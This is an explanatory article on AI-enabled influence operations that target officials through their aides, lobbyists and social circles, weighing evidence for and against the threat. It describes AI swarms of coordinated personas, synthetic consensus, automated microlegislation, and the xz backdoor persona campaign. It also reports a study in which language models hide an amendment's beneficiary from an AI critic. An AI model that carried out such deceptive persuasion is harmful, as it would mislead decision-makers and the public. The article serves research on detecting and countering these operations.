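# AI-driven manipulation of decision-makers through their advisers, lobbyists and social circles, and whether societies can absorb fabricated information at scale

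## How information reaches people who make decisions

AI-driven manipulation of decision-makers is the use of AI to deceive people who hold public power, such as ministers, legislators and regulators, so that they decide differently than they would with honest information. A deceiver can approach an official directly, with a forged email or a cloned voice, or go through other people, such as the aide who summarises the morning's post, the lobbyist who sends a draft amendment, the professor who testifies or the former colleague who rings at the weekend. Officials learn much of what they know from people like these. Researchers disagree about whether AI makes the indirect route possible with little money or effort, and about how public trust and institutions are affected when anyone can fabricate plausible information in bulk.

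### The circle around an official

A legislator may have to take a position on pesticide residues, pension rules and a harbour loan in a single week, and is unlikely to be an expert on any of them. Decision-makers therefore rely on other people for information. These advisers, staff, lobbyists, experts, journalists, colleagues and friends make up a decision-maker's circle.

Staff choose which papers reach an official's desk and write the summary on top. Lobbyists, paid by companies, unions and campaign groups to press their interests, supply facts and often ready-made legal text. Experts lend authority that an official can point to when a decision is attacked. Constituents express their opinions through letters, calls and public meetings. Friends may know little about the subject, but the official trusts them and may not think to check what they pass on.

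Members of the US Congress rely heavily on their staff. A member of the House of Representatives may employ up to 18 full-time aides, and a senator's office can have dozens. The most senior aides, usually the chief of staff and the legislative director, weigh what constituents and interest groups want and recommend supporting a bill, opposing it or issuing a statement. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports that some scholars worry these aides act as "unelected representatives". It also cites earlier research which found that members who exchange senior staff behave more alike than their other characteristics would predict.

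### How well congressional staff know their constituents

Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues emailed the top policy aides in every House and Senate office in August 2016 to find out whether the people who write these recommendations have an accurate picture of the voters. They received replies from 101 aides in 91 offices. The response rate of 9.6% is low but ordinary for Congress, where many offices forbid staff to answer surveys. The respondents resembled senior staff as a whole on most measures, but Democratic offices were overrepresented (54% of the sample, against 43% of all senior staff).

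Each aide used a slider from 0 to 100 to guess what share of people in the member's district or state agreed with each of five policies. The researchers compared these guesses with estimates of actual opinion, which came mainly from a national survey of about 50,000 people. They estimated opinion in each district with a standard statistical method that models how opinion varies with people's characteristics and location, then weights the results by who lives in the district.

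| Policy | Actual support, lowest to highest constituency | How staff misjudged it |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on gun sales | 73–95% | 91% of aides guessed too low |
| Limits on carbon dioxide emissions | 50–82% | 78% guessed too low |
| Repeal of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law | 39–69% | Every Democratic aide guessed too low, nearly every Republican aide too high |
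| Higher minimum wage | 57–90% | Nearly all Republican aides guessed too low; Democrats also tended to, by less |
| Infrastructure spending | 72–86% | Nearly all Republican aides guessed too low; Democrats also tended to, by less |

On gun checks, even the guesses of aides who expected their boss to win re-election by only two points were off by about 43 percentage points. Long service in Congress did not make the guesses more accurate, and a tight race generally did not either. Imprecise polling cannot explain the gap, because the polling estimates on carbon fall within about seven points of independent local polls, and 72% of the aides who answered that question missed by more than seven. The errors did track the aides' own opinions. Supporters' and opponents' guesses differed by 17 points on infrastructure and by 36 on guns.

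Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups had a less accurate picture of their constituents, and so did aides whose bosses received more campaign money from the industries concerned. These are correlations, and an aide with a skewed picture may prefer groups that share it. The business groups in the survey were also mostly the conservative ones, so the data cannot show which trait matters.

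The survey included two experiments designed to give better evidence about cause. One dealt with donors, a subject on which aides have reason not to be frank. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative or an aide from the other party, and reported how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their boss's campaign. Nobody had to say which items applied. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, and the difference suggests that about 45% of aides had changed their perspective after speaking with a donor. Because there were so few respondents, the margin of error runs from just below zero to nearly 100%, so the figure is weak evidence even for the direction of the effect and gives almost no information about its size.

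The other experiment bears more directly on deception. Aides imagined that their office had received letters about a pending bill, and the researchers randomly varied the number of letters, which side they took, how alike they sounded and who the writers said they were. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of aides considered the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for ordinary constituents and 29% for members of a nonprofit citizens' group. The groups were small (17 to 36 aides each), the letters were hypothetical, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. Still, changing the sender's stated identity was enough to change how representative aides thought the letters were, and a forger can easily invent that identity. However, aides were not significantly more likely to say they would mention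 the employees' letters to their boss, or give them more weight in their advice, than letters from ordinary constituents.

In follow-up interviews with 18 of the respondents, aides described how their offices handle real letters. Offices generally log every call, email, letter and fax in a database, sort the messages by issue and count those for and against. Staff often include the counts when they recommend how to vote, and at a weekly meeting they review with the member which subjects are drawing the most mail. Some aides said they could tell whether a writer lived in the district. Counting messages gives outsiders a reason to fabricate them, as someone did on a huge scale in 2017 with comments to the US communications regulator.

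Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues measured aides' perceptions of public opinion, not votes, on five issues in one election year. The errors they found did not require forgeries or computers. Any claim about how AI affects officials has to start from a baseline in which well-placed aides already misread the public badly and organised interests contribute to their errors.

### Lobbying and covert manipulation

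Much of the influence in that study was lawful and fairly open. A telecommunications lobbyist whom Hertel-Fernandez had interviewed for earlier research explained that after a company gets its workers to write to a member of Congress, its lobbyists can tell the member at their next meeting that the company has 3,500 workers in the district who care about the issue. The member may resent the pressure but knows it comes from the company.

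In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. Deception of officials usually takes one of three forms, which are often combined. An operator may hide their identity, as when a foreign intelligence service writes under the name of a graduate student; make false claims; or fake independence, so that ten submissions from one client look like the work of ten unconnected citizens. Faked independence is the hardest to police, because every statement in the ten submissions may be true.

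A persona is an invented or stolen identity, with a name, a history and a style, that an operator uses to deal with real people. Astroturfing means making a paid or organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. The telecommunications workers would have been an example if they had not existed or had never agreed to write. An influence operation is an organised effort to change what people believe or decide while hiding who is behind it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* defines the term similarly, covering efforts to influence "decision-making processes" as well as public debate, provided that some of the activity is covert. A covert scheme aimed at a single minister's adviser therefore counts, even if the public never sees it.

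The main form of AI involved is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can write, converse and, with added tools, carry out tasks. Propagandists can use a commercial model instead of building their own, or they can train a smaller existing model further for persuasion, a possibility that *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) raised early on. An AI agent is an LLM set up with memory and tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

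In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes finding a Russian-speaking espionage group that had automated much of its phishing, the sending of deceptive messages to gain access to accounts. The group's AI-driven workflows researched and registered web domains, sent the emails and tracked which recipients fell for them. People intervened mainly to refine the instructions. The group was breaking into computers rather than persuading anyone, but most of the work of cultivating an official's acquaintances also consists of writing to many strangers and following up on their replies. Some researchers expect operators to run groups of coordinated AI personas, known as AI swarms.

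### From material to decision

To change a decision by deception, an operator has to produce material, gain access to the target, change the target's beliefs and change the decision. Any of these steps can fail, and success at one does not show that the next succeeded.

Renée DiResta, who spent years analysing influence operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, also distinguishes between production, persuasion and power in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). She writes that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether the campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question. Access should be treated as a separate step, since an official's circle exists partly to keep strangers out.

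There is little dispute that AI makes influence operations easier to produce. DiResta, in *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, recalled that after the Observatory got research access to an early OpenAI model in 2020, it quickly became clear that such models could make these operations cheaper, larger and better written. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a study of recent campaigns for the research firm Graphika, confirm that content is now produced faster and at greater scale.

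Twitter released the posts of six covert networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that had targeted the 2022 US midterm elections. DiResta reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the networks produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333, about 84%, got no likes. DiResta writes that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". The lack of engagement is a serious failure for an operation that needs a large audience, but it is less reassuring about an approach to an adviser, where one answered email may be enough.

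An AI system can likewise be able to change people's minds without having access to them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI systems in controlled studies now change minds better than expert humans do, but argues that there is no evidence of this happening outside those studies. Study participants have agreed to talk with the AI, so the experimenter has already secured access to them.

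Decision-makers can also be misled about what the public believes. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, by Jackson and Hendrix (2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University discuss 11 false stories that a Russian campaign planted about President Zelenskyy of Ukraine, including one about his wife spending a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had used such words in connection with Zelenskyy before, so the researchers could measure each story's share of the conversation by counting the posts on X that contained them. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy. Linvill argues that an operation can influence policymakers by changing what they think the public believes, even if it changes nobody's mind about Zelenskyy. The counts do not show that any policymaker was misled,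 but the congressional survey makes the mechanism plausible, since it found aides misjudging their own constituents' views by 40 points.

Influence on the decision itself is the hardest step to prove. An official may believe a lie and still vote with the party, or may already have planned to vote the way the lie encouraged. According to SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), analysts can assess influence rigorously only by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done without the operation. That comparison is rarely possible for a single decision by one minister.

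### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who find an operation cannot wait for that kind of proof, so they usually measure how far the operation has spread. They commonly use six categories that Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at Graphika, proposed in *The Breakout Scale*, published by Brookings in 2020.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
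| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media repeat the material |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

The Breakout Scale relies on things that anyone can observe and check. Analysts can apply it without measuring whether the targets changed their behaviour, according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*. This makes it quick to use, but also means that most of its categories describe access. OpenAI used the scale in 2024 to judge several campaigns that had misused its models and concluded that none had achieved much impact, Defense One (2024) reported.

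The Breakout Scale is poorly suited to operations that target a decision-maker's circle. A persona that spends six months befriending a minister's adviser doesn't need a large audience, and would score near the bottom until the minister acted. A low score is good evidence that an operation failed to go viral, but not of what happened in private messages. Anthropic ran into this problem in April 2025, when it exposed a service that ran fake social media personas for paying clients. The company called for new ways to evaluate operations that work through relationships and community ties. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* takes up that call.

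### Three positions

Some researchers think AI can now automate the manipulation of officials through their advisers and friends, because software can study, approach and cultivate the people around an official, which was once too expensive. Others think the danger is overstated, because access and trust remain hard to gain even when text is easy to produce, and societies adapt to new kinds of fakery as they have before. A third group worries less about the deception of any single minister than that abundant fabrication will erode trust faster than institutions can respond.

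## The case that manipulation through advisers and friends can be automated

Lobbyists already influence officials through the people around them, and much of their work consists of reading public records, working out who matters to whom, and writing to people. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist affiliated with Harvard, argued in a January 2023 New York Times essay that AI could automate this work. The essay, which Schneier republished online as *AI and Political Lobbying*, appeared weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

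### Finding the weak points

Sanders and Schneier worried more about careful targeting than about floods of automated letters and comments. They wrote that an AI system trained on the right data could pick out key legislators and the people who influence them, and could "identify the weakest points in the policymaking system and ruthlessly exploit them". In their example, the system first searches for members of Congress who have sway over party leaders but a public profile so low that few others compete for their attention. It then looks for the interest group with the most influence on such a member's public positions. Finally, it estimates what size of donation would influence that group, or directs advertisements at the group's members. The client therefore reaches the legislator only through an organisation the legislator already listens to.

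Each of those steps may be lawful, and the people who take them call them lobbying. Sanders and Schneier expected AI to increase the speed and reach of this work. Human lobbyists rely on decades of experience, which makes them scarce and expensive, and their firms tend to stay within one state because laws and procedures vary widely between states. Software could be used in every legislature at once, and there would be plenty of data to train it on, because open societies publish most of what their legislatures do.

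In a second essay, *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (MIT Technology Review, March 2023), they explained how the targeting might work. They described legislators, lobbyists and agencies as points in a network, linked by relationships through which messages and campaign contributions travel. A model trained on past cases could estimate, for instance, how likely a contribution of a given size is to flip a legislator's vote on an amendment.

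Sanders and Schneier's main evidence that politics is predictable enough for this kind of automation comes from the political scientist Amy McKay. She examined 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that the Senate Finance Committee considered in 2009, and the positions and donations of 866 lobbying groups. McKay found cases in which lobbyists' comments went directly into amendments. Amendments were also more likely to pass when the groups behind them had given money to particular senators on the committee. The study covered one committee's work on one bill, and McKay already knew the outcomes. It supports the idea that influence follows patterns, but finding a new opening during a negotiation is harder. Sanders and Schneier called the full-scale use of such tools "theoretical, but plausible".

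### Small changes that few readers notice

McKay also coined the term microlegislation for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests, sometimes in ways a reader would not expect. As an example of a bill that hides its beneficiary, Sanders and Schneier cite a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy advocates liked it, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it because they wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

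An automated microlegislator would need three parts. A language model would propose changes to the text and predict whether a human reader would notice their effect. An economic model would estimate how much each change would be worth to the client. A network model would plan how to get the best one passed. Sanders and Schneier imagined such a system generating millions of possible amendments and keeping the few worth the most to the client. A team of lobbyists can take days or weeks to produce and compare a handful of amendments.

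They noted that someone still has to walk the halls of the legislature and someone has to pay, so they expected AI to benefit mainly those who already have access and money. As of March 2023, they had not seen any lobbying firm use such tools, according to The Washington Times (2023). AI has since entered the drafting process on the legislators' side. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), Sanders and Schneier write that "AI is writing law today", because it takes only one legislator or assistant who uses it to draft a bill.

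In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), John Nay of Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics tested an OpenAI model on part of a lobbyist's job by asking it whether bills were relevant to particular companies. Nay gave the model summaries of congressional bills and companies' descriptions of their own business. It answered correctly for 75.1% of 485 bill-company pairs, about 20 more pairs than it would have by answering "not relevant" every time (70.9%). The preceding model had scored only 52.2%, however, and Nay expected the improvement to continue.

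The model also drafted letters to the bills' sponsors. Its first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, endorsed a plan for Medicare to negotiate drug prices, which a drug company's lobbyist would be unlikely to do. Nay told the model to seek changes that would raise the company's profits and to present them as serving broader purposes. The next letter still praised the bill but asked that negotiators take the costs of research, manufacturing and marketing into account. A person had to notice that the first letter was useless. Nay did not test whether either letter would persuade anyone.

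Nay expected companies to cut back on that human checking because automation is cheaper and faster. Nay wrote that lobbying "may be the first crack in AI influence on public policy", and worried less about deliberate fraud than about many automated letters gradually moving policy towards outcomes that citizens had not chosen. Cheaper lobbying could also, in Nay's view, help charities and individuals who cannot afford a professional.

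*Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2025), a later study with Nay among the researchers, tested whether a model can conceal whom an amendment helps. One AI system played a lobbyist and amended real congressional bills to benefit a particular company without making this obvious. Another played a critic and tried to pick out that company from a list of 4 to 12. With first drafts, the critic succeeded in 43% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. After the lobbyist revised its drafts in response to the critic's objections, the success rate fell by 14 to 42 percentage points. With the largest model it fell from 84% to 41%, while the share of intended benefits that the text still delivered fell only from 96% to 84%.

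Dogra and colleagues did not test whether people could spot the beneficiary. The critic was told that there was a hidden beneficiary and given a shortlist that included the answer, which a legislative aide would not have. But an aide usually knows who sent the amendment and can ask colleagues about it. The models are also old and small by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to how either side would do today.

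### AI swarms

Sanders and Schneier left personal contact to human lobbyists. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) have since argued that AI personas could take over much of the social side of an influence operation too. The group of 22 includes computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. They begin with the attempt by Russia's Internet Research Agency to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016. 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't attribute this to technical shortcomings alone, but they think it shows how cost and slowness limit manual operations.

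They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories,
- work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content,
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond,
- need little human oversight, and
- can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same material on a schedule, which made them easy to recognise. The article names five advances that could remove this weakness, and its reference list shows how much research supports each.

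| Advance | What the researchers expect | Research they cite for it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | One operator runs thousands of personas, which adapt locally and synchronise from time to time | An experiment in which groups of AI agents developed shared norms |
| Network mapping | Agents find receptive communities and adapt their approach to each one | A simulation of manipulation on a social network, and a 2017 experiment that placed simple bots in human groups |
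| Human-like variety | Different faces, slang and posting times get past detectors that look for copies | A study of how to detect coordinated accounts |
| Self-testing | The swarm tries out millions of small variations and spreads the ones that work | None |
| Permanent presence | Personas stay in a community for a long time and gradually change its language and norms | An overview of how machines affect human culture |

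Schroeder and colleagues say they distinguish documented trends from projections. As documented trends, they report that readers rate AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people, and that conversations with AI shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies. They also cite deepfakes (AI-made recordings of things that real people never said or did) in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, as well as the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network. The network copies articles across hundreds of websites that have few human visitors, apparently so that companies training AI models will collect them.

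The swarm is a projection, and the article gives no example of an operation with all five properties. It describes the harms as "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where social media platforms reward coordinated messages from unclear sources. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, published in October 2026, still lists basic testing as a research priority. It recommends measuring the degree of each property and looking for signs, such as human editing of AI-written messages, that would help distinguish a partly autonomous swarm from a campaign in which people make the strategic decisions and use AI as a tool.

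In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested how AI agents coordinate by putting 50 of them on a simulated social network. Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. No human directed the operators' choices. In one version the operators knew only their goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to discuss and vote on strategy. Operators that knew their teammates but held no meetings coordinated almost as closely as those that met. A swarm of AI agents may therefore need very little management, although the experiment had only ten operators, a simulated audience, and three runs of each version.

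Three of the Science article's authors later helped build a much larger simulation. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran campaigns in which 1,000 AI operators tried to influence 10,000 simulated civilians. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns lowered average trust in public institutions by 0.34 points and raised trust in Russia by 0.13 points, relative to runs without operators. They also ran one campaign with 10,000 operators and 100,000 civilians.

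These shifts depend on a formula that the researchers chose. Each time a civilian encounters a relevant message, the program shifts the civilian's opinion by the product of the message's persuasiveness (as rated by an AI judge), the civilian's trust in the source, and several other factors. The model therefore assumes that messages can persuade, and Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation does show that software can plan and run a campaign with thousands of coordinated personas from start to finish.

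Schroeder and colleagues write mostly about citizens on public platforms. They describe politicians as frequent sources of manipulation and possible targets of harassment, but don't discuss deceiving them through their advisers. Extending the argument to an official's circle is an inference, and some of the five advances apply there better than others. Lasting memory and permanent presence help anyone who wants to befriend an adviser. Self-testing is much less useful, because testing a million variations requires a very large audience and an official may have only 15 close associates. A clumsy first approach to any of them could end the attempt.

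### Which tasks become cheaper

AI reduces the cost of at least four tasks involved in reaching an official through other people. The first is research, which means gathering and summarising what a person has published, said and worked on. The second is choosing an intermediary, the problem that Sanders and Schneier's network model is meant to solve. The third is maintaining personas for months, each with a consistent history, style and set of opinions. The fourth is holding long conversations, which requires remembering in June what each person said in March. Human operators could do all of this, but Olejnik and colleagues point out that they were expensive and slow, and could not easily pass as many different people over long periods.

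A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much labour automation could save. Suppose an operator wants to influence 20 officials, each of whom has 15 associates worth cultivating. Contacting all 300 associates once a week for 26 weeks takes 7,800 exchanges. If a person needs half an hour per exchange to reread the earlier messages and write a suitable reply, the campaign takes 3,900 hours, or nearly four people working full time for half a year.

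An intelligence service can easily afford four people. The Internet Research Agency reportedly had hundreds of employees and a budget of several million dollars. For a campaign of this size, AI therefore matters most to operators with less money, such as a company, a campaign group or a single person. AI also makes much larger campaigns practical. Without it, the same routine for all 535 members of Congress would take about 104,000 hours, or the full-time work of 100 people. If software does the writing and a person spends two minutes checking each exchange, the original campaign falls from 3,900 hours to 260, or ten hours a week.

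Other things stay scarce even when writing costs almost nothing. The associates have no more time to read than before, so if many operators write to them, each message gets less attention. A persona needs a past that holds up if someone phones a supposed former employer. It also needs something to offer, such as inside information, money or an invitation, and Sanders and Schneier thought people would have to supply the money and the access. An operator can avoid inventing identities by recruiting real people to pass on AI-written messages under their own names, which Olejnik and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda". The operator then has to find recruits and keep them quiet.

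A campaign becomes harder to keep secret as it grows. If each of 15 associates around one official independently has a 1% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the contact during the half-year, the chance that at least one reports it is about 14%. With 300 associates, it is about 95%. A single report might not expose the whole campaign, because investigators would have to connect that persona with the others, and human-like variety is supposed to make this difficult. The more the personas have in common, such as a cause, a set of targets or a supplier of fake photographs, the less that variety protects the campaign.

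### One source that looks like five

When writing costs nothing, it is also easier to create a synthetic consensus, in which a single operator makes it look as if many independent people agree. Schroeder and colleagues consider this one of the main dangers of swarms. A crowd's combined judgement can be better than an expert's, but only if its members judge independently, so people who mistake one operator for a crowd will give the apparent agreement too much weight.

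A second calculation, also with invented numbers, shows how large the error can be. An official thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a proposed rule will close factories in the region. Five people then tell the official that it will. If each report is twice as likely to reach the official when the claim is true as when it is false, it has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each independent report doubles the odds.

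| What the five reports really are | Combined likelihood ratio | Resulting odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent reports | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| One report, repeated five times | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| One fabrication, which the operator would send whether or not the claim is true | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

An official who treats the five reports as independent ends up 89% sure, when the evidence justifies at most 33%. No single report has to be very convincing. The reports might reach the official through a lobbyist, a local employer, a journalist, an old friend and a member of staff, and four of those people might sincerely believe what they are passing on.

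This can happen without AI or any deception. Five honest advisers who have read the same newspaper article are also one source, and an official who counts them as five makes the same mistake. Repeating a claim has always been easy, but making the repetitions look unrelated used to take work, because someone had to invent different voices and histories and keep them apart. If a swarm can do that, adding a fifth apparently independent source takes the operator almost no effort. The calculation also assumes that the official gives every report full weight. An official who asks each of the five where they heard the claim may quickly discover that the reports have a common origin.

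### The xz backdoor

A small group of personas has already worn down a decision-maker in this way, apparently without AI. The target was Lasse Collin, the founder and maintainer of xz, a free file-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. The software engineer Russ Cox reconstructed what happened in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, harmless improvements. In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" started complaining by email that Tan's contributions were taking too long to be accepted, although Cox's timeline shows that Collin had already accepted four. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone was still maintaining the Java version of xz, and Collin apologised for being slow. On its research site Securelist, the security company Kaspersky lists Tan, Kumar and Ens as the three identities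 that pressed Collin to hand over the project that summer.

The Intercept (2024) reported that Collin eventually made Tan a co-maintainer, which allowed Tan to add code without anyone else's approval. In February 2024 Tan inserted a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in. A persona called Hans Jansen and two others then urged major Linux distributors to adopt the new version, according to Dark Reading's *Attacker Social-Engineered Backdoor Code Into XZ Utils*. It was still unclear whether one person or a small team was behind all of them. Andres Freund, a researcher at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor within weeks.

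Collin decided what went into xz, and the people on its mailing list were part of his circle. The personas made it seem to him that several unconnected users were losing patience, while a capable helper happened to be available. The complaints amounted to a few emails, but building Tan's reputation took more than two years of useful contributions. AI systems now write competent code as well as emails, so an operator could run many such contributors on many projects at once and would need only one maintainer to give in.

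Others may already have tried the same approach by hand. In April 2024 two organisations that support open-source software warned that the attack on xz "may not be an isolated incident". One of them, the OpenJS Foundation, had intercepted a similar attempt after receiving a suspicious series of emails, according to *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024). *Open-source developers face a potential social-engineering crisis* (Axios, 2024) reported that the organisations had thwarted such attempts on three JavaScript projects. Open-source projects are unusually exposed because their maintainers routinely give responsibility to people they have never met, whereas a minister's adviser can ask to meet a new acquaintance in person or ring a mutual friend.

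## The case that the danger is overstated and societies adapt

Many researchers who study misinformation expect AI to change much less than Schroeder and colleagues fear. They argue that fabricated material has small effects, whoever or whatever produces it, and that people and institutions learn to cope with new kinds of fakery. Either argument could be right without the other, since the effects could be small even if nobody adapted, and people could adapt even if the lies do serious damage in the meantime. Nearly all the evidence comes from voters, so applying it to officials takes some care.

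### Why more falsehood may not find more readers

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that making falsehoods easier to produce helps them spread only if they were scarce or if people wanted more of them than they could find, and that neither was true. Lies already took little effort to write, and many false posts go unnoticed. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country but are more popular in more corrupt ones, which suggests that demand explains the difference. Heavy consumers of misinformation tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans, and they go looking for it. Because attention is limited, an extra million false posts would mostly compete with existing ones.

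They did not expect better-made fakes to matter much either, because most people get their news from a few well-known outlets and rarely see anything else. AI can also improve reliable journalism. For misinformation to benefit more than reliable news, they wrote, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much. For example, suppose someone reads 98 reliable articles and 2 false ones a month. If AI makes the reliable articles 10% more appealing, the person reads about 10 more of them. For the person to read as many additional false articles, those would have to become 490% more appealing, which is 49 times the improvement in the reliable ones.

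This calculation weights every article equally. That is reasonable for a voter forming a general picture of the world, but an official may read 98 sound briefings and then act on a forged letter that arrives the night before a vote.

*Don't Panic (Yet)*, a longer paper on elections by Simon and Altay (2025), adds evidence that persuasion is hard even for people who can pay to reach an audience. It cites an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Mercier, described people as "much too hard rather than too easy to influence".

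Simon and Altay also think the source of a message matters more than its quality. A blurry phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a sharp one from an ordinary social media user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can sharpen the video but does little to improve the reputation of whoever posts it.

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews how much false and extreme content people see. Posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds, although the press widely repeated Facebook's statement that the posts may have reached 126 million Americans. Untrustworthy websites received between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. In one study, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical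 content.

Budak and colleagues concluded that the risk of harm is greatest among the few people who consume the most misinformation, and that average exposure is a poor guide to it. They were writing about citizens with extreme views, but average exposure is an even poorer guide to the risk for officials. If an operator sent fabricated reports only to 20 ministers, national exposure would not measurably change. The studies in the review also track websites and social media, so they would miss a private email to an aide. Some researchers dispute the reassuring reading even for the public. Scientific American described a "vigorous debate" among academics, and cited a commentary in *Nature* that called online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

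### Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign

Most studies of influence operations count posts, but *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) compares what people had in their feeds with how their opinions changed. The researchers surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their timelines.

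About 15 people, 1% of the users, accounted for 70% of all exposures to the Russian posts, and 10% of users accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's timeline contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 posts from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median user's timeline contained no Russian posts. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their timelines as Democrats or independents, so the posts went mainly to people who already favoured Donald Trump.

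Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views more between surveys. They found no meaningful relationship for eight policy issues, general ideology or how far apart people thought the two candidates were. They also found none for voting, including when they counted Clinton supporters who switched to a third party or stayed at home. In their central estimate, exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in the vote for Trump, with a range from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

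Failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none, so the researchers also calculated how large an effect the data could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion, they could rule out anything above a fifth of a standard deviation, conventionally a small effect. The result for votes is less conclusive, because Trump's margin in Michigan was only 0.23 points, well within the estimated range of effects. A real effect of that size is still unlikely, since the heaviest recipients were committed Republicans.

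The study is observational, covers one platform and draws its estimates largely from a few heavily exposed partisans. It is still good evidence that a large covert campaign can reach millions of people and change very little. It is much weaker evidence about approaches to insiders. Eady and colleagues note that their findings do not cover hacking or phishing, which Russia allegedly used in the same election to obtain and release damaging information about political opponents. They also note that the reaction to an operation could have more effect than the operation itself. Congress held hearings on whether Russia had swayed voters through social media, so a campaign that apparently changed few votes still took up a good deal of legislators' time.

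### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

About half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, and many people expected AI fakes to disrupt those elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases of AI use in *WIRED* magazine's database. They reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice openly used a cloned version of it to talk to voters.

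Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, in each of the 39 deceptive cases, similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, using actors or photo and video editors. Many people didn't use AI at all. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a video so that the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appeared to predict victory for his rival. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated ones.

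Simon and Altay collected counts from several other places, which point the same way.

| Where | What researchers or companies counted | How much of it involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen, about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% were deepfakes |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified | Less than 1% |

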